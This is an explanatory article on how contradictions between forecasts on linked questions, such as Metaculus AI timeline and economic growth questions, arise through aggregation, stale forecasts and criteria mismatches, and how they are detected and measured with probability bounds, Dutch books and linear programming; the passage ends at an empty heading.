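# Inconsistent Forecasts on Linked Questions: How They Are Detected and Repaired

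## What it means for forecasts on linked questions to be coherent

A forecasting platform is a website that publishes a probability, date or quantity for each of its questions about the future, on topics such as elections, wars, prices and technology. Many of these questions constrain one another. Anyone who thinks human-level AI will exist by 2035 must also think it will exist by 2040, so the probability for 2040 cannot be lower than the probability for 2035. Other links are less strict. For example, human-level AI might make the world economy grow at unprecedented speed, so a forecast of one event bears on a forecast of the other, but only for people who accept that AI might have this effect.

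Questions are linked when their possible answers constrain one another, either by logic or by an assumption about the world. Each question usually has its own page and its own respondents, and a platform can publish a forecast for one without checking it against the others, so the published forecasts can contradict each other. Determining exactly when they do takes some elementary probability theory, most of it settled by the 1950s, and some knowledge of where the forecasts come from.

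### From many opinions to one number

One of the two main methods platforms use is to ask each forecaster for a probability. Metaculus does this and publishes the median, or middle value, giving recent forecasts more weight. In the platform's own example, Alex puts an event at 80% and Bailey puts it at 60%, so the site shows 70%. Cedar joins a day later at 20%, and the median falls to 60%. After the third day Bailey withdraws, and it falls to 50%. The published figure has dropped twenty points although none of the three has changed their mind. Forecasters don't stake money, and according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, their incentives are leaderboards, medals and tournament prizes.

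In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to profit by buying at any price below 70 cents, and someone who thinks it less likely than the price implies expects to profit by taking the other side. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* gives the example of a buyer of "Yes" at 70 cents matched with a buyer of "No" at 30 cents, who together put up the dollar that one of them will collect. Observers read the 70-cent price as a 70% probability.

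The price a prediction market displays may not be one at which anyone can trade. Polymarket shows the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer, so a bid of $0.34 and an offer of $0.40 appear as 37%. If the two are more than ten cents apart, it shows the last trade instead, however old. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, a trader can sell Yes at 71 cents or buy it at 74, and sell No at 26 or buy it at 29. Both pairs of prices come from the same orders, since an offer to sell Yes at 74 cents is equivalent to a bid of 26 cents for No. The exchange's matching therefore keeps the Yes and No prices on a single contract consistent to within the spread, but it does not do this for separate contracts on linked events.

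The aggregate, in what follows, means the single number a platform publishes for its crowd, whether a median, a mean or a market price.

### One table behind all the numbers

Take two events. Let A be "human-level AI by 2040", meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Let B be "a year of 30% world growth by 2040", against roughly 3% in an ordinary recent year. Either can happen with or without the other, which leaves four possibilities. A joint distribution assigns a probability to each of them, and the four must add up to 100%. These numbers are only an illustration:

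| | B happens | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 12% | 38% | 50% |
| A does not | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| Total | 13% | 87% | 100% |

The table determines every forecast about A and B. The probability of A is the total of its row, 50%. The probability of B given A is the share of A's row in which B happens, 12 out of 50, or 24%.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, call a list of stated probabilities coherent if at least one probability distribution gives every event on the list exactly its stated value. No forecaster needs to have such a distribution in mind.

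A collection of forecasts can be incoherent even when every small group within it is coherent, as Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues point out in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. Suppose forecasters give each of three events a 50% probability and put the chance of any two happening together at zero. The forecasts for any two of the events are coherent, but the full set is not, because three events that never overlap would need a total probability of 150%. Checking the whole set at once quickly becomes computationally demanding, since the number of combinations of outcomes doubles with each new event and reaches 1,024 for ten logically unrelated events.

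### Links that logic supplies

Some questions constrain each other purely because of what they ask.

| Link | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Same event worded twice | The two probabilities are equal | "Human-level AI by 2040" 50%; the same event in other words 62% |
| Complements | They add up to 100% | Human-level AI by 2040, 60%; no human-level AI by 2040, 50% |
| Implication | The implied event is at least as probable | A year of 30% growth, 8%; a year of at least 15% growth, 5% |
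| Exclusive and exhaustive outcomes | They add up to 100% | Arrival before 2035, 35%; from 2035 to 2049, 40%; later or never, 35% |
| Earlier and later deadlines | The later deadline is at least as probable | By 2035, 45%; by 2040, 40% |
| Conditional and unconditional | P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not A) × P(not A) | P(A) 50%; P(B given A) 24%; P(B given not A) 2%; P(B) 30% |

The complements A and "not A" concern the same event, so a forecast of 50% for "not A" is also a forecast of 50% for A. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures contradictions in AI systems' forecasts by the profit a trader could make from them. It derives its formula for complements from its formula for paraphrases by replacing the second forecast with one minus the forecast for the negation.

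When outcomes exclude each other and cover every case, their probabilities should add up to 100%. A Metaculus question group can hold several such outcomes on one page, but Metaculus computes each outcome's aggregate separately and does not force the aggregates to add up to 100%. Forecasters can also skip questions in the group.

The rule for deadlines is a case of implication, and it also applies between questions of different formats. On Metaculus date questions, forecasters spread their probability over a range of possible dates. If the median answer to "When will human-level AI arrive?" is 2038, the crowd gives at least a 50% chance of arrival by 2040. A forecast of 40% on a yes-or-no question about arrival by 2040 contradicts that.

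The rule in the last row is the law of total probability, which splits B into the part that happens with A and the part that happens without it. With the numbers in the table, it gives 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 13%, but the stated forecast for B is 30%. Because the result is a weighted average of 24% and 2%, no value of P(A) can bring it to 30%, so at least one of the forecasts about growth has to change.

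### Links that need a premise

Suppose one page gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and another gives a 5% chance of a year of 30% economic growth by then. These forecasts are logically consistent, though many people feel that something is wrong with the pair. Both numbers hold if there is a 5% chance that both happen, a 45% chance that only the AI arrives, a 50% chance that neither happens, and no chance of the growth without the AI. Someone could hold exactly this view, perhaps because they expect shortages of energy, factories or permits to slow the economy whatever the software can do.

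A 50% forecast for human-level AI by 2040 and a 5% forecast for a year of 30% economic growth by 2040 contradict each other only under a premise about how the two events depend on each other. One such premise is that human-level AI by 2040 would bring such a year by 2040 with a probability of at least 60%. The growth forecast must then be at least 0.6 × 50%, which is 30%, so 5% is far too low. A forecaster can resolve the contradiction by dropping either forecast or the premise, though whether to drop the premise is a question for economics.

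Forecasters also make assumptions without noticing. An analyst who multiplies 50% by 5% to get a 2.5% chance of both events has assumed that the two are independent, which is an odd assumption for AI and growth. Deadlines can also hide a premise. AI that arrives in late 2040 has no time to produce a year of 30% growth by 2040, so a premise that sounds reasonable if AI arrives in 2030 may be unreasonable if it arrives in 2039.

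### What two numbers imply without any premise

Two bare probabilities still limit what can be true of the events together. The probability that both happen lies between these bounds:

P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B), because whenever both happen, each happens.

P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1, because P(A or B) cannot exceed 1.

When that lower bound is negative, zero replaces it. For events at 70% and 80%, the probability of both is between 50% and 70%, and assuming independence gives 56%. The bounds cannot be narrowed without more information, since some joint distribution reaches each end. For the pair at 50% and 5%, the bounds are zero and 5%.

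A bound on the conditional probability follows:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A), by the definition of conditional probability.

P(A and B) ≤ P(B), so P(B given A) ≤ P(B) / P(A).

For the same pair this gives 5/50, so anyone who accepts both published numbers must believe that, if human-level AI arrives by 2040, the chance of a 30% year by then is at most 10%. This is much more useful than saying that the numbers look odd together, because people can argue about it directly. An economist who thinks 60% is closer to the truth must disagree with at least one of the two forecasts. If a platform also ran a conditional question, one about B that counts only if A happens, and its forecast was 25%, the three numbers would be incoherent without any added premise. The bound is uninformative when B is at least as probable as A, because the ratio is then 100% or more.

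### Bets that lose whatever happens

The classic argument against incoherence is that it can expose a forecaster to a certain loss of money. Suppose a forecaster will take either side of a bet at odds that match their stated probabilities. At 45%, they will pay $45 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens, and they will also sell that ticket for $45. A Dutch book is a set of such bets, each fair by the forecaster's own probabilities, that together lose the forecaster money whatever happens.

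In 1937 Bruno de Finetti showed that probabilities assigned to finitely many events are free of Dutch books if and only if they are coherent, meaning that some probability measure agrees with all of them (as stated in Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). If the probabilities come from a single distribution, every bet at those odds has an average payoff of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can lose in every case. The converse has a geometric proof. Each list of probabilities can be plotted as a point, and the coherent lists form a solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes, with each event marked 1 or 0. A flat surface can always separate a point outside that shape from the shape, and the tilt of the surface gives the stakes of the Dutch book.

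The forecasts for two deadlines, 45% for human-level AI by 2035 and 40% for 2040, show how it works. An opponent sells the forecaster a $100 ticket on 2035 for $45 and buys from them a $100 ticket on 2040 for $40. The forecaster's payoffs are:

| When human-level AI arrives | Ticket bought on 2035 | Ticket sold on 2040 | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | +$55 | −$60 | −$5 |
| 2036 to 2040 | −$45 | −$60 | −$105 |
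| After 2040 or never | −$45 | +$40 | −$5 |

The forecaster loses at least $5 and possibly $105.

Philosophers have disputed this argument for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* stresses that being exposed to a sure loss is not the same as losing. The forecaster can decline to bet, or may never meet an opponent who exploits the inconsistency, and an opponent who took the opposite side of the same bets would give the forecaster a sure gain. The objection is especially strong for a crowd, because the medians on two Metaculus questions are not one person's forecasts and nobody there has agreed to bet.

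Market prices come from real orders, so a trader can try to profit when they contradict each other. A set of trades at current prices that profits whatever happens is called arbitrage. Trading costs let small contradictions persist, though. If the two deadline contracts showed midpoints of 45 and 40 cents with spreads of three cents each, the trader would sell the first at 43.5 cents and buy the second at 41.5. The spreads reduce the apparent gap from five cents to two, before fees, and the trader's money may be tied up for years.

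A second argument for coherence doesn't involve bets, so it suits platforms that only keep score. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, where lower is better. Hess and Levine restate a theorem that for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set that scores better however events turn out. For example, forecasts of 45% by 2035 and 40% by 2040 can be replaced with 42.5% for both deadlines. The summed squared error then falls from 0.6625 to 0.6613 if the AI arrives by 2035, from 0.5625 to 0.5113 if it arrives in the five years after, and from 0.3625 to 0.3613 otherwise. The improvement is certain, but tiny in two of the three cases. Its guaranteed size depends on how far the forecasts must move to become coherent, which is measured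 separately.

A coherent forecast can still be a bad one. Andrews warns that an agent can satisfy every axiom and still have a terrible prior, or set of starting beliefs. Someone who gives 2% to human-level AI by 2035 and 3% by 2040 is coherent. If it then arrives in 2034, their summed squared error is 1.90, nearly three times that of an incoherent forecaster who gave 45% and 40%. The theorem on scores guarantees that some coherent set of forecasts beats the incoherent one, but many other coherent sets do worse.

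A contradiction also doesn't show which forecast is wrong. Raising the 2040 forecast to 45% would make the pair coherent, and so would lowering the 2035 forecast to 40%, or changing the forecasts to 30% for 2035 and 50% for 2040. Coherence can be checked without waiting until 2040, but choosing among these repairs requires evidence about AI.

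## How consistent people can produce an inconsistent crowd

Two published forecasts can contradict each other even when everyone behind them has coherent beliefs. This can happen when different people answered the two questions, when the platform combines answers with a rule that doesn't preserve coherence, when some answers are outdated, or when the resolution criteria (the written conditions that decide a question) link the events less tightly than the titles suggest. People also contradict themselves, and psychologists have measured how much.

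### Different people on each question

Suppose one question is about human-level AI by 2040, and another is about a year of 15% world growth by 2040 that human-level AI brings about. The growth cannot happen without the AI, so it cannot be the likelier of the two. Imagine equal numbers of sceptics and enthusiasts, with everyone in a group holding the same views:

| | Human-level AI | AI-driven growth | Growth if the AI arrives (second column ÷ first) |
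|---|---|---|---|
| Each sceptic | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Each enthusiast | 60% | 20% | 33% |
| Mean of everyone | 35% | 10.5% | 30% |

Each forecaster here is coherent, and so is the mean of all their forecasts. But forecasters choose which questions to answer. If only the sceptics answer the AI question and only the enthusiasts answer the growth question, the platform publishes a 10% chance of the AI and a 20% chance of the growth, even though the growth requires the AI.

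A partial mismatch is harder to notice. Suppose both groups answer the AI question, giving a mean of 35%, but only the enthusiasts answer the growth question, giving 20%. These two numbers are coherent, so no test of coherence can catch the problem. But a reader who divides 20% by 35% will conclude that growth has a 57% chance if the AI arrives, far above what even the enthusiasts believe.

Crowds on linked questions can differ greatly in size. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus listed about 1,900 forecasters on its question about the first general AI system and 35 on a question about world growth five years after such a system. The 35 chose to answer that question, so they are unlikely to be a random sample of the 1,900, though the counts alone don't show that their views are unusual.

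### Means, medians and log-odds

If the same people answer every question and each person's forecasts are coherent, the mean of their forecasts is coherent too. If each person's probabilities for a set of exclusive outcomes add up to 100%, so do the averages. If each person gives an event at least as high a probability of happening by 2040 as by 2035, the average probability is also at least as high for 2040. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, lists this first among the arguments for averaging probabilities, a method known as linear pooling.

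Medians don't have this property. Take three forecasters who disagree about who will build the first human-level AI:

| | American company | Chinese company | Anyone else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Forecaster 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Forecaster 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
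| Mean of log-odds | 26.8% | 26.8% | 26.8% | 80.5% |

The medians leave 70% of the probability unaccounted for, because only one person thinks each outcome is likely, and that person's high forecast doesn't affect the median. Medians can also sum to more than 100%. If each forecaster instead gave 10% to a different outcome and 45% to each of the other two, every median would be 45% and the sum would be 135%.

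Medians do preserve the order that an implication requires. If the median forecast for human-level AI by 2035 is 40%, at least half the forecasters gave 40% or more for 2035. Each of them, being coherent, gave at least that much for 2040, so the median for 2040 is also at least 40%. Medians also keep the probabilities of an event and its complement summing to 100%, since the median of "100% minus each forecast" is 100% minus the median. The contradictions that medians create therefore involve sums over three or more events, as with the list of possible builders, or the law of total probability.

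Even mean forecasts can be inconsistent once conditional questions are included. In the population of sceptics and enthusiasts, the mean answer to "how likely is the growth if the AI arrives?" is halfway between 10% and 33%, or about 22%, but dividing the mean forecasts for the two events gives 30%. These differ because dividing the means gives more weight to people who think the AI is likely, whereas averaging the conditional answers counts everyone equally. A platform that published all three means would look incoherent even though each forecaster's answers were coherent.

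The last row of the table averages log-odds. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 80% is odds of 4, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this method, logarithmic pooling, as taking a geometric mean of the forecasts and rescaling the result to add up to 1. If a platform pools each yes-or-no question separately, it doesn't rescale across the three pages, so the row adds up to only 80.5%. Rescaling corrects the sum, but, as Pettigrew notes, only by imposing coherence on the result.

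The answer then depends on how the page groups the outcomes. Pooling the three-way forecasts and then adding the two companies' probabilities gives 67%. If the page offers only "an American or Chinese company" and "anyone else", the forecasters give the companies 90%, 90% and 20%, and the pooled figure is 73%. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes this as part of a trade-off. Logarithmic pooling, unlike linear pooling, gives the same result whether experts update on new data before or after pooling. Only linear pooling gives the same result whether outcomes are added together before or after pooling, so no formula does both. Some statisticians aren't worried by the inconsistency, because the pooled numbers aren't any one person's beliefs.

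### Forecasts that nobody has refreshed

Suppose five forecasters all give human-level AI a 30% chance by 2035 and a 45% chance by 2040. After an impressive result, all five privately raise these to 55% and 70%. The 2035 question is popular, so everyone updates it, but only two remember to update the 2040 question. The forecasts for 2040 are now 45, 45, 45, 70 and 70, so the platform, which displays the median, shows 55% by 2035 and 45% by 2040.

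Metaculus gives recent forecasts extra weight, which helps. In this example, the published 2040 figure jumps to 70% once a fresh forecast counts for more than one and a half old ones. But with these weights, one person can count for much more on one question than on another, and then the median is no longer guaranteed to preserve order, even if the same people answered both.

Metaculus acknowledged the problem when it introduced a button for reaffirming old forecasts. It wrote in *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* that some forecasts "grow stale" and that sorting by oldest prediction brings those to the top. Forecasters can also withdraw a forecast they don't want to keep updating. This removes the stale number, but it also removes the forecaster from that question's crowd, so linked questions that had forecasts from different dates can end up with forecasts from different people instead.

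The effect can be large for AI questions, because the medians move quickly. On 20 June 2026, Metaculus showed a median of June 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI system and February 2033 for the first "general" one. In a later snapshot from the same year, the medians were September 2027 and November 2030. A forecaster who had matched the June median for general AI and not updated since would have had a forecast more than two years later than the new median.

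### Titles and criteria

Going by their titles, these two questions look nested. A general AI system should surely also count as a weakly general one, so the weakly general date should come first. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post, reproduces the criteria, and they have surprisingly little in common:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test (judges must fail to tell the AI from a person) of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
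| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of common-sense pronoun puzzles; a 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% on average across a large set of academic subjects, and at least 75% in each |
| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari; solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |

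A system can meet every condition in the right-hand column without meeting the limit on SAT exams or the Atari game condition. A company could build a system that qualifies as general AI but has seen too many SAT papers, which would leave the weakly general question open. So a forecaster can coherently give general AI a 40% chance by some date and weakly general AI only 35%. Perhaps in a quarter of the cases where general AI arrives, no system has met the SAT condition. That leaves a 30% chance that both arrive, and a 5% chance that weakly general AI arrives alone brings its total to 35%. The order that the titles suggest depends on the assumption that companies will bother to meet and demonstrate the smaller conditions.

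Criteria can also change while a question is open. By March 2026, the general AI question, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, still required the 90% average but no longer required the 75% minimum in every subject. The minimum is harder to reach than the average, so dropping it could make the expected date earlier without any news about AI. People who forecast before the change and never updated have, in effect, answered a different question from those who forecast after it.

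### Fifty-seven months or twenty-six

*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compares the median forecasts on three questions. At the time of the post, the medians were 14 April 2026 for weakly general AI and 26 January 2031 for general AI, 57 months apart. The third question, on how many months would pass after a weak AGI (artificial general intelligence), had a median of only 25.82.

Going by its title, that question, which the Metaculus user casens opened on 30 December 2021, covers the time from a "(weak) AGI" to "the first superintelligent AI". The post's writer reported that it used the same definition of strong AI as the general AI question, but couldn't tell which definition of weak AGI it used. The title is about superintelligence, though, and Metaculus has defined a superintelligent AI as one that can do any task people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them.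 Such a system could assemble the model car and pass the exams, so superintelligence should arrive no earlier than general AI, apart from delays in testing and announcement, and the mismatch gets worse. The wording could reduce the mismatch only if the "weak AGI" from which the time is measured were harder, and therefore later, than the weakly general AI of the other question.

The three medians have moved since:

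| Snapshot | Weakly general AI | General AI | Months between the medians | Median of the gap question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forum post | April 2026 | January 2031 | 57 | 25.8 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | about 68 | 32.8 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | about 38 | 28.1 |

The October 2025 figures come from the Metaculus question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the newest also come from Metaculus. The mismatch was 31 months, then 35, and is now about 10. Most of the improvement came from the general AI median, which shifted earlier by about two and a half years.

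There is a good reason not to subtract one median from another. Take three coherent forecasters:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 2026 | 2046 | 20 years |
| Forecaster 2 | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| Forecaster 3 | 2034 | 2035 | 1 year |
| Median | 2030 | 2035 | 1 year |

The medians are five years apart, but the median gap is one year. The same table could describe a single forecaster who finds the three scenarios equally likely, so this mismatch doesn't require different populations.

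For waiting times, the discrepancy is usually in the direction seen on Metaculus. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each month without weakly general AI is equally likely to bring it, with a median wait of 24 months, and expects the same of the wait from there to the next system. The median total wait is then about 58 months, well over the 48 months from adding the two medians, because a long delay at either stage makes the total long. The medians for the two systems are 34 months apart, 42% more than the median gap of 24. In the newest snapshot, the excess is about 35%. The crowd's forecast of the gap is also more lopsided than in this example, since the middle half of its distribution runs from 8.45 to 117 months. So the newest figures could arise even if every forecaster is consistent. In the earlier figures, the medians are more than twice as far apart as the median gap, which would take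 longer delays in the tail or an additional cause to explain.

The difference between two mean dates equals the mean gap. In the three-forecaster table, the mean dates are 2030 and mid-2037, and the mean gap is 7.3 years. But a mean depends heavily on the longest waits. In November 2024, the gap question had a median of 42 months, with 10.7% of the probability above 600 months. That 10.7% alone puts the mean above 64 months, and a forecaster who gives any chance to "never" has no finite mean.

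The inconsistency probably also comes partly from different people forecasting each question. In the newest snapshot, the gap question had 357 forecasters and the others had about 1,800 and 1,900, so at least four fifths of each larger crowd had not forecast the gap. The gap question also had 51 comments, against more than 650 on each of the others, which hints that fewer people are updating their forecasts on it. Metaculus isn't a market, so the inconsistency isn't the unexploited arbitrage opportunity that one commenter on the forum post suspected.

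An older complaint about the same questions is harder to assess because it depends on what "the first AGI" means. In the forum discussion *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, the writer was puzzled that strong AI was expected eleven years after weak AI, but superintelligence only about ten months after "the first AGI". A reply called this an inconsistency that others had pointed out at least twice before. The forecasts conflict only if "the first AGI" means weak AI, and in that case lopsided uncertainty could hardly explain the difference.

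### When one person is incoherent

So far we have assumed that every forecaster is coherent, but people are not always coherent. The best-known evidence is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman named Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

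Their experiment with professionals is closer to a forecasting platform. At a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked 115 participants for probabilities of events in the following year. One group gave an average of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other gave an average of 0.47% to a more detailed event, a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. Both groups came from the same congress, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the whole story seem more likely. Forecasts of growth "caused by human-level AI" could be inflated in the same way.

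Critics have argued that people in these experiments don't use "probable" in the mathematical sense. Tversky and Kahneman's own data give the criticism some support. In a problem about a health survey, the error rate fell from 65% to 25% when they asked how many of 100 participants fitted each description instead of what percentage did.

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a more general account, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and a more explicit description brings more supporting evidence to mind. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested this on physicians in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). Each physician read about the same heart-attack patient and estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for death in hospital, 26% for death within a year of leaving, 55% for survival of one to ten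 years, and 69% for longer survival. They add up to 164% rather than 100%. A platform that gives each outcome its own page and its own crowd repeats this design.

Costello and Watts, in *Surprisingly Rational* (2014), argued that much of this is random error. In their model, a person recalls past cases and misreads each one with probability d. The average estimate for an event with true probability p is then (1 − d)p + d(1 − p), or d + (1 − 2d)p, which pulls estimates towards 50%. Over n exclusive and exhaustive outcomes, the average estimates add up to 1 + (n − 2)d. If d is 10%, the estimates for two outcomes still add up to 100%, but those for four add up to 120% and those for ten to 180%. Averaging over a large crowd removes the scatter but not this pull towards 50%. Random error can't explain everything, though. To produce the physicians' 164%, d would have to be 32%, and then no average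 estimate could be below 32%, but they gave death in hospital 14%.

### Deciding whether a gap is real

The checks below start with the cheapest.

1. Read both sets of criteria in full, including definitions, deadlines and later edits. Write down the rule that the two forecasts seem to break. If the criteria don't supply it, write down the linking premise that does.
2. Take both forecasts from the same day and look at how recently people updated each. If one crowd has moved sharply in the past few weeks and the other hasn't, wait or ask people to refresh their forecasts.
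3. Work out whether the aggregation rule preserves the rule in question. Three medians that add up to 30% may be harmless. A later deadline below an earlier one can't come from plain medians of the same coherent people.
4. Find the people who answered both questions and recompute the two aggregates for them alone, with equal weights. If the contradiction disappears, it came from the difference between the crowds or from the weights.
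5. If it persists, test each person's forecasts separately. This is also the only way to find contradictions that the aggregate hides, since people who err in opposite directions can produce a coherent median.

The last two steps need individual forecasts, but a platform's public pages usually show only the aggregate and the number of forecasters. An outsider can often show that the published numbers could have come from a crowd of consistent forecasters, as with the newest Metaculus medians, but can rarely show that any particular forecaster was inconsistent.

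## Measuring how far a set of forecasts is from coherent

Each rule for linked questions compares only a few forecasts, so a contradiction that involves more of them can go undetected. One general test covers all the rules at once. It also measures how large a contradiction is, which is useful because few sets of published forecasts are perfectly coherent, and a gap of half a point matters much less than a gap of thirty points.

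### Listing the possible worlds

A possible world is one complete combination of answers to all the questions, like one of the four cells in the earlier table for AI and growth. To test a set of forecasts, we list every world that logic allows, give each an unknown probability, and set each forecast equal to the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which its event happens. The forecasts are coherent if some set of nonnegative probabilities that sum to 1 satisfies every equation.

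Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, gives the example of a doctor who believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, but whose data show each gene in just 60% of patients. Three genes allow eight worlds, and the doctor's hypothesis rules out the four with fewer than two genes. Write w12 for the probability that a patient has genes 1 and 2 only, w123 for all three, and so on. The equations are:

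- Gene 1: w12 + w13 + w123 = 0.6
- Gene 2: w12 + w23 + w123 = 0.6
- Gene 3: w13 + w23 + w123 = 0.6
- Total: w12 + w13 + w23 + w123 = 1

Adding the three gene equations gives 2(w12 + w13 + w23) + 3w123 = 1.8. The weights sum to 1, so the left side must be at least 2, and no distribution fits. If the doctor had measured only two of the genes, the data would have fit the hypothesis.

For larger sets, a computer does this with linear programming, a standard method for checking whether a system of linear equations and inequalities has a solution and for finding a solution that maximizes or minimizes a chosen quantity.

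Conditional forecasts fit into the same system. A 25% forecast for B given A means that P(A and B) − 0.25 × P(A) = 0, which is linear because both probabilities are sums of the unknowns and 0.25 is a known number. The earlier forecasts were 50% for human-level AI by 2040, 5% for a year of 30% growth by then, and 25% for the growth given the AI. With these numbers, the equation requires a 12.5% probability that both happen, but the growth forecast allows at most 5%. The test also needs a forecast for the parent (the event conditioned on), because a distribution that gives the parent zero probability makes both terms zero and satisfies the equation whatever the conditional forecast is.

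### When the list gets long

The number of worlds doubles with each logically unrelated question, so thirty questions give about a billion worlds and a hundred give more than 10^30. Logical links between questions often reduce the number. Twenty questions about whether the same event will happen by different deadlines allow only 21 worlds, because the earliest deadline the event meets is one of the twenty, or it misses them all.

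The general problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Finger notes that it remains NP-complete even for some kinds of logical formula where it is easy to decide whether the formulas can all be true together. Checking is quick because a solution can always be short. If k forecasts are coherent, some distribution over at most k + 1 worlds produces them, so a list of 31 worlds and their probabilities is enough to prove that thirty forecasts are coherent.

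In practice, the difficulty is smaller than the theory suggests. Programs start with a few worlds and add another only when it would bring them closer to a solution. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, cite work that handled thousands of probabilities this way. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) reports that problems with very few or very many constraints are quick to solve, and that solving times peak sharply near the point where about half of all problems have a solution. For a platform's few dozen questions on one topic, the harder job is probably specifying correctly which worlds the resolution criteria allow.

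Another approach is to work out, once, every inequality that coherent forecasts must satisfy. Each inequality corresponds to a facet, or flat side, of the shape that the coherent sets of forecasts form. Abramsky (2020), in *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics*, traces the idea to George Boole, who called these inequalities "conditions of possible experience". Physicists now use them because some quantum experiments violate them. For two events and their conjunction, *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument and the Bell Inequalities* (2007) gives the full list, which amounts to the upper and lower bounds on P(A and B) given earlier. Any forecasts for those three events that satisfy the bounds are coherent.

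With three events and their pairs, new inequalities appear. One of them is:

P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) ≤ 1

The inequality holds because the left side equals 0, 1, 1 or 0 in any world where none, one, two or three of the events happen. The earlier example of three events at 50% each, with no chance of any two together, gives 1.5 and violates it. Lists of such inequalities soon become unmanageable. A set of 15 probabilities in *New optimal tests of quantum nonlocality* has 684 facets, and finding them is computationally hard, as *Contexts in quantum, classical and partition logic* points out. So the usual choice is between the linear program, which catches every inconsistency, and a short list of checks that can miss some.

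### Distance from coherence

The linear program gives a yes or a no. To get a size, let the forecasts move and find the smallest movement that makes them coherent. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) defined inconsistency this way, and the answer depends on how one adds up the movements:

| Forecasts | Largest single change | Total change | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
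| Human-level AI by 2035, 45%; by 2040, 40% | 2.5 points | 5 points | 0.00125 |
| An event 50%, its complement 60% | 5 points | 10 points | 0.005 |
| An event 89%, its complement 1% | 5 points | 10 points | 0.005 |
| Two unrelated pairs, each 50% and 60% | 5 points | 20 points | 0.01 |

The largest change doesn't add up separate contradictions. The total change does, so it is better for finding out how much is wrong on a whole platform, but a platform with ten times as many questions tends to have a larger total even if its forecasters are no more careless. Squared change is directly linked to accuracy, because moving to the nearest coherent set lowers the summed squared error by at least the sum of squared changes, however the questions resolve. For the two deadlines, the guaranteed reduction is 0.00125, which equals the actual reduction in two of the three cases worked out earlier.

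Letting a conditional forecast move as well is harder, because its equation then multiplies two unknowns. De Bona and Finger describe a fix by the computer scientist Nico Potyka, which keeps the 0.25 fixed and lets the equation P(A and B) − 0.25 × P(A) = 0 miss by some amount. The largest miss can then be as small as 3.3 points, with the AI forecast falling from 50% to 46.7%, the growth forecast rising from 5% to 8.3%, and the conditional falling from 25% to 17.9%. The conditional moves seven points, but the measure multiplies that movement by the probability of the parent. Counting the movement in full gives a distance of 4.4 points and requires solving a quadratic equation. The two methods can differ greatly when the parent has a 1% chance, because a conditional forecast could be wrong by fifty points and count for only half a point.

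De Bona and Finger prove that no measure of incoherence can be zero only for coherent sets, change smoothly as forecasts change, and also ignore every forecast that belongs to no minimal contradictory group, meaning a contradictory group that contains no smaller one. Their counterexample, adapted to AI events, has forecasts of 51% for "human-level AI and fast growth", 50% for "human-level AI without fast growth" and 80% for "human-level AI". The only minimal contradictory group is the pair at 51% and 50%, because the two events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to 101%. On its own, that pair could be repaired by lowering each forecast by half a point. But the two would then add up to 100%, which would make human-level AI certain and contradict the 80% forecast. The smallest repair of all three forecasts moves each by seven points.

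### Guaranteed profit is the same measure

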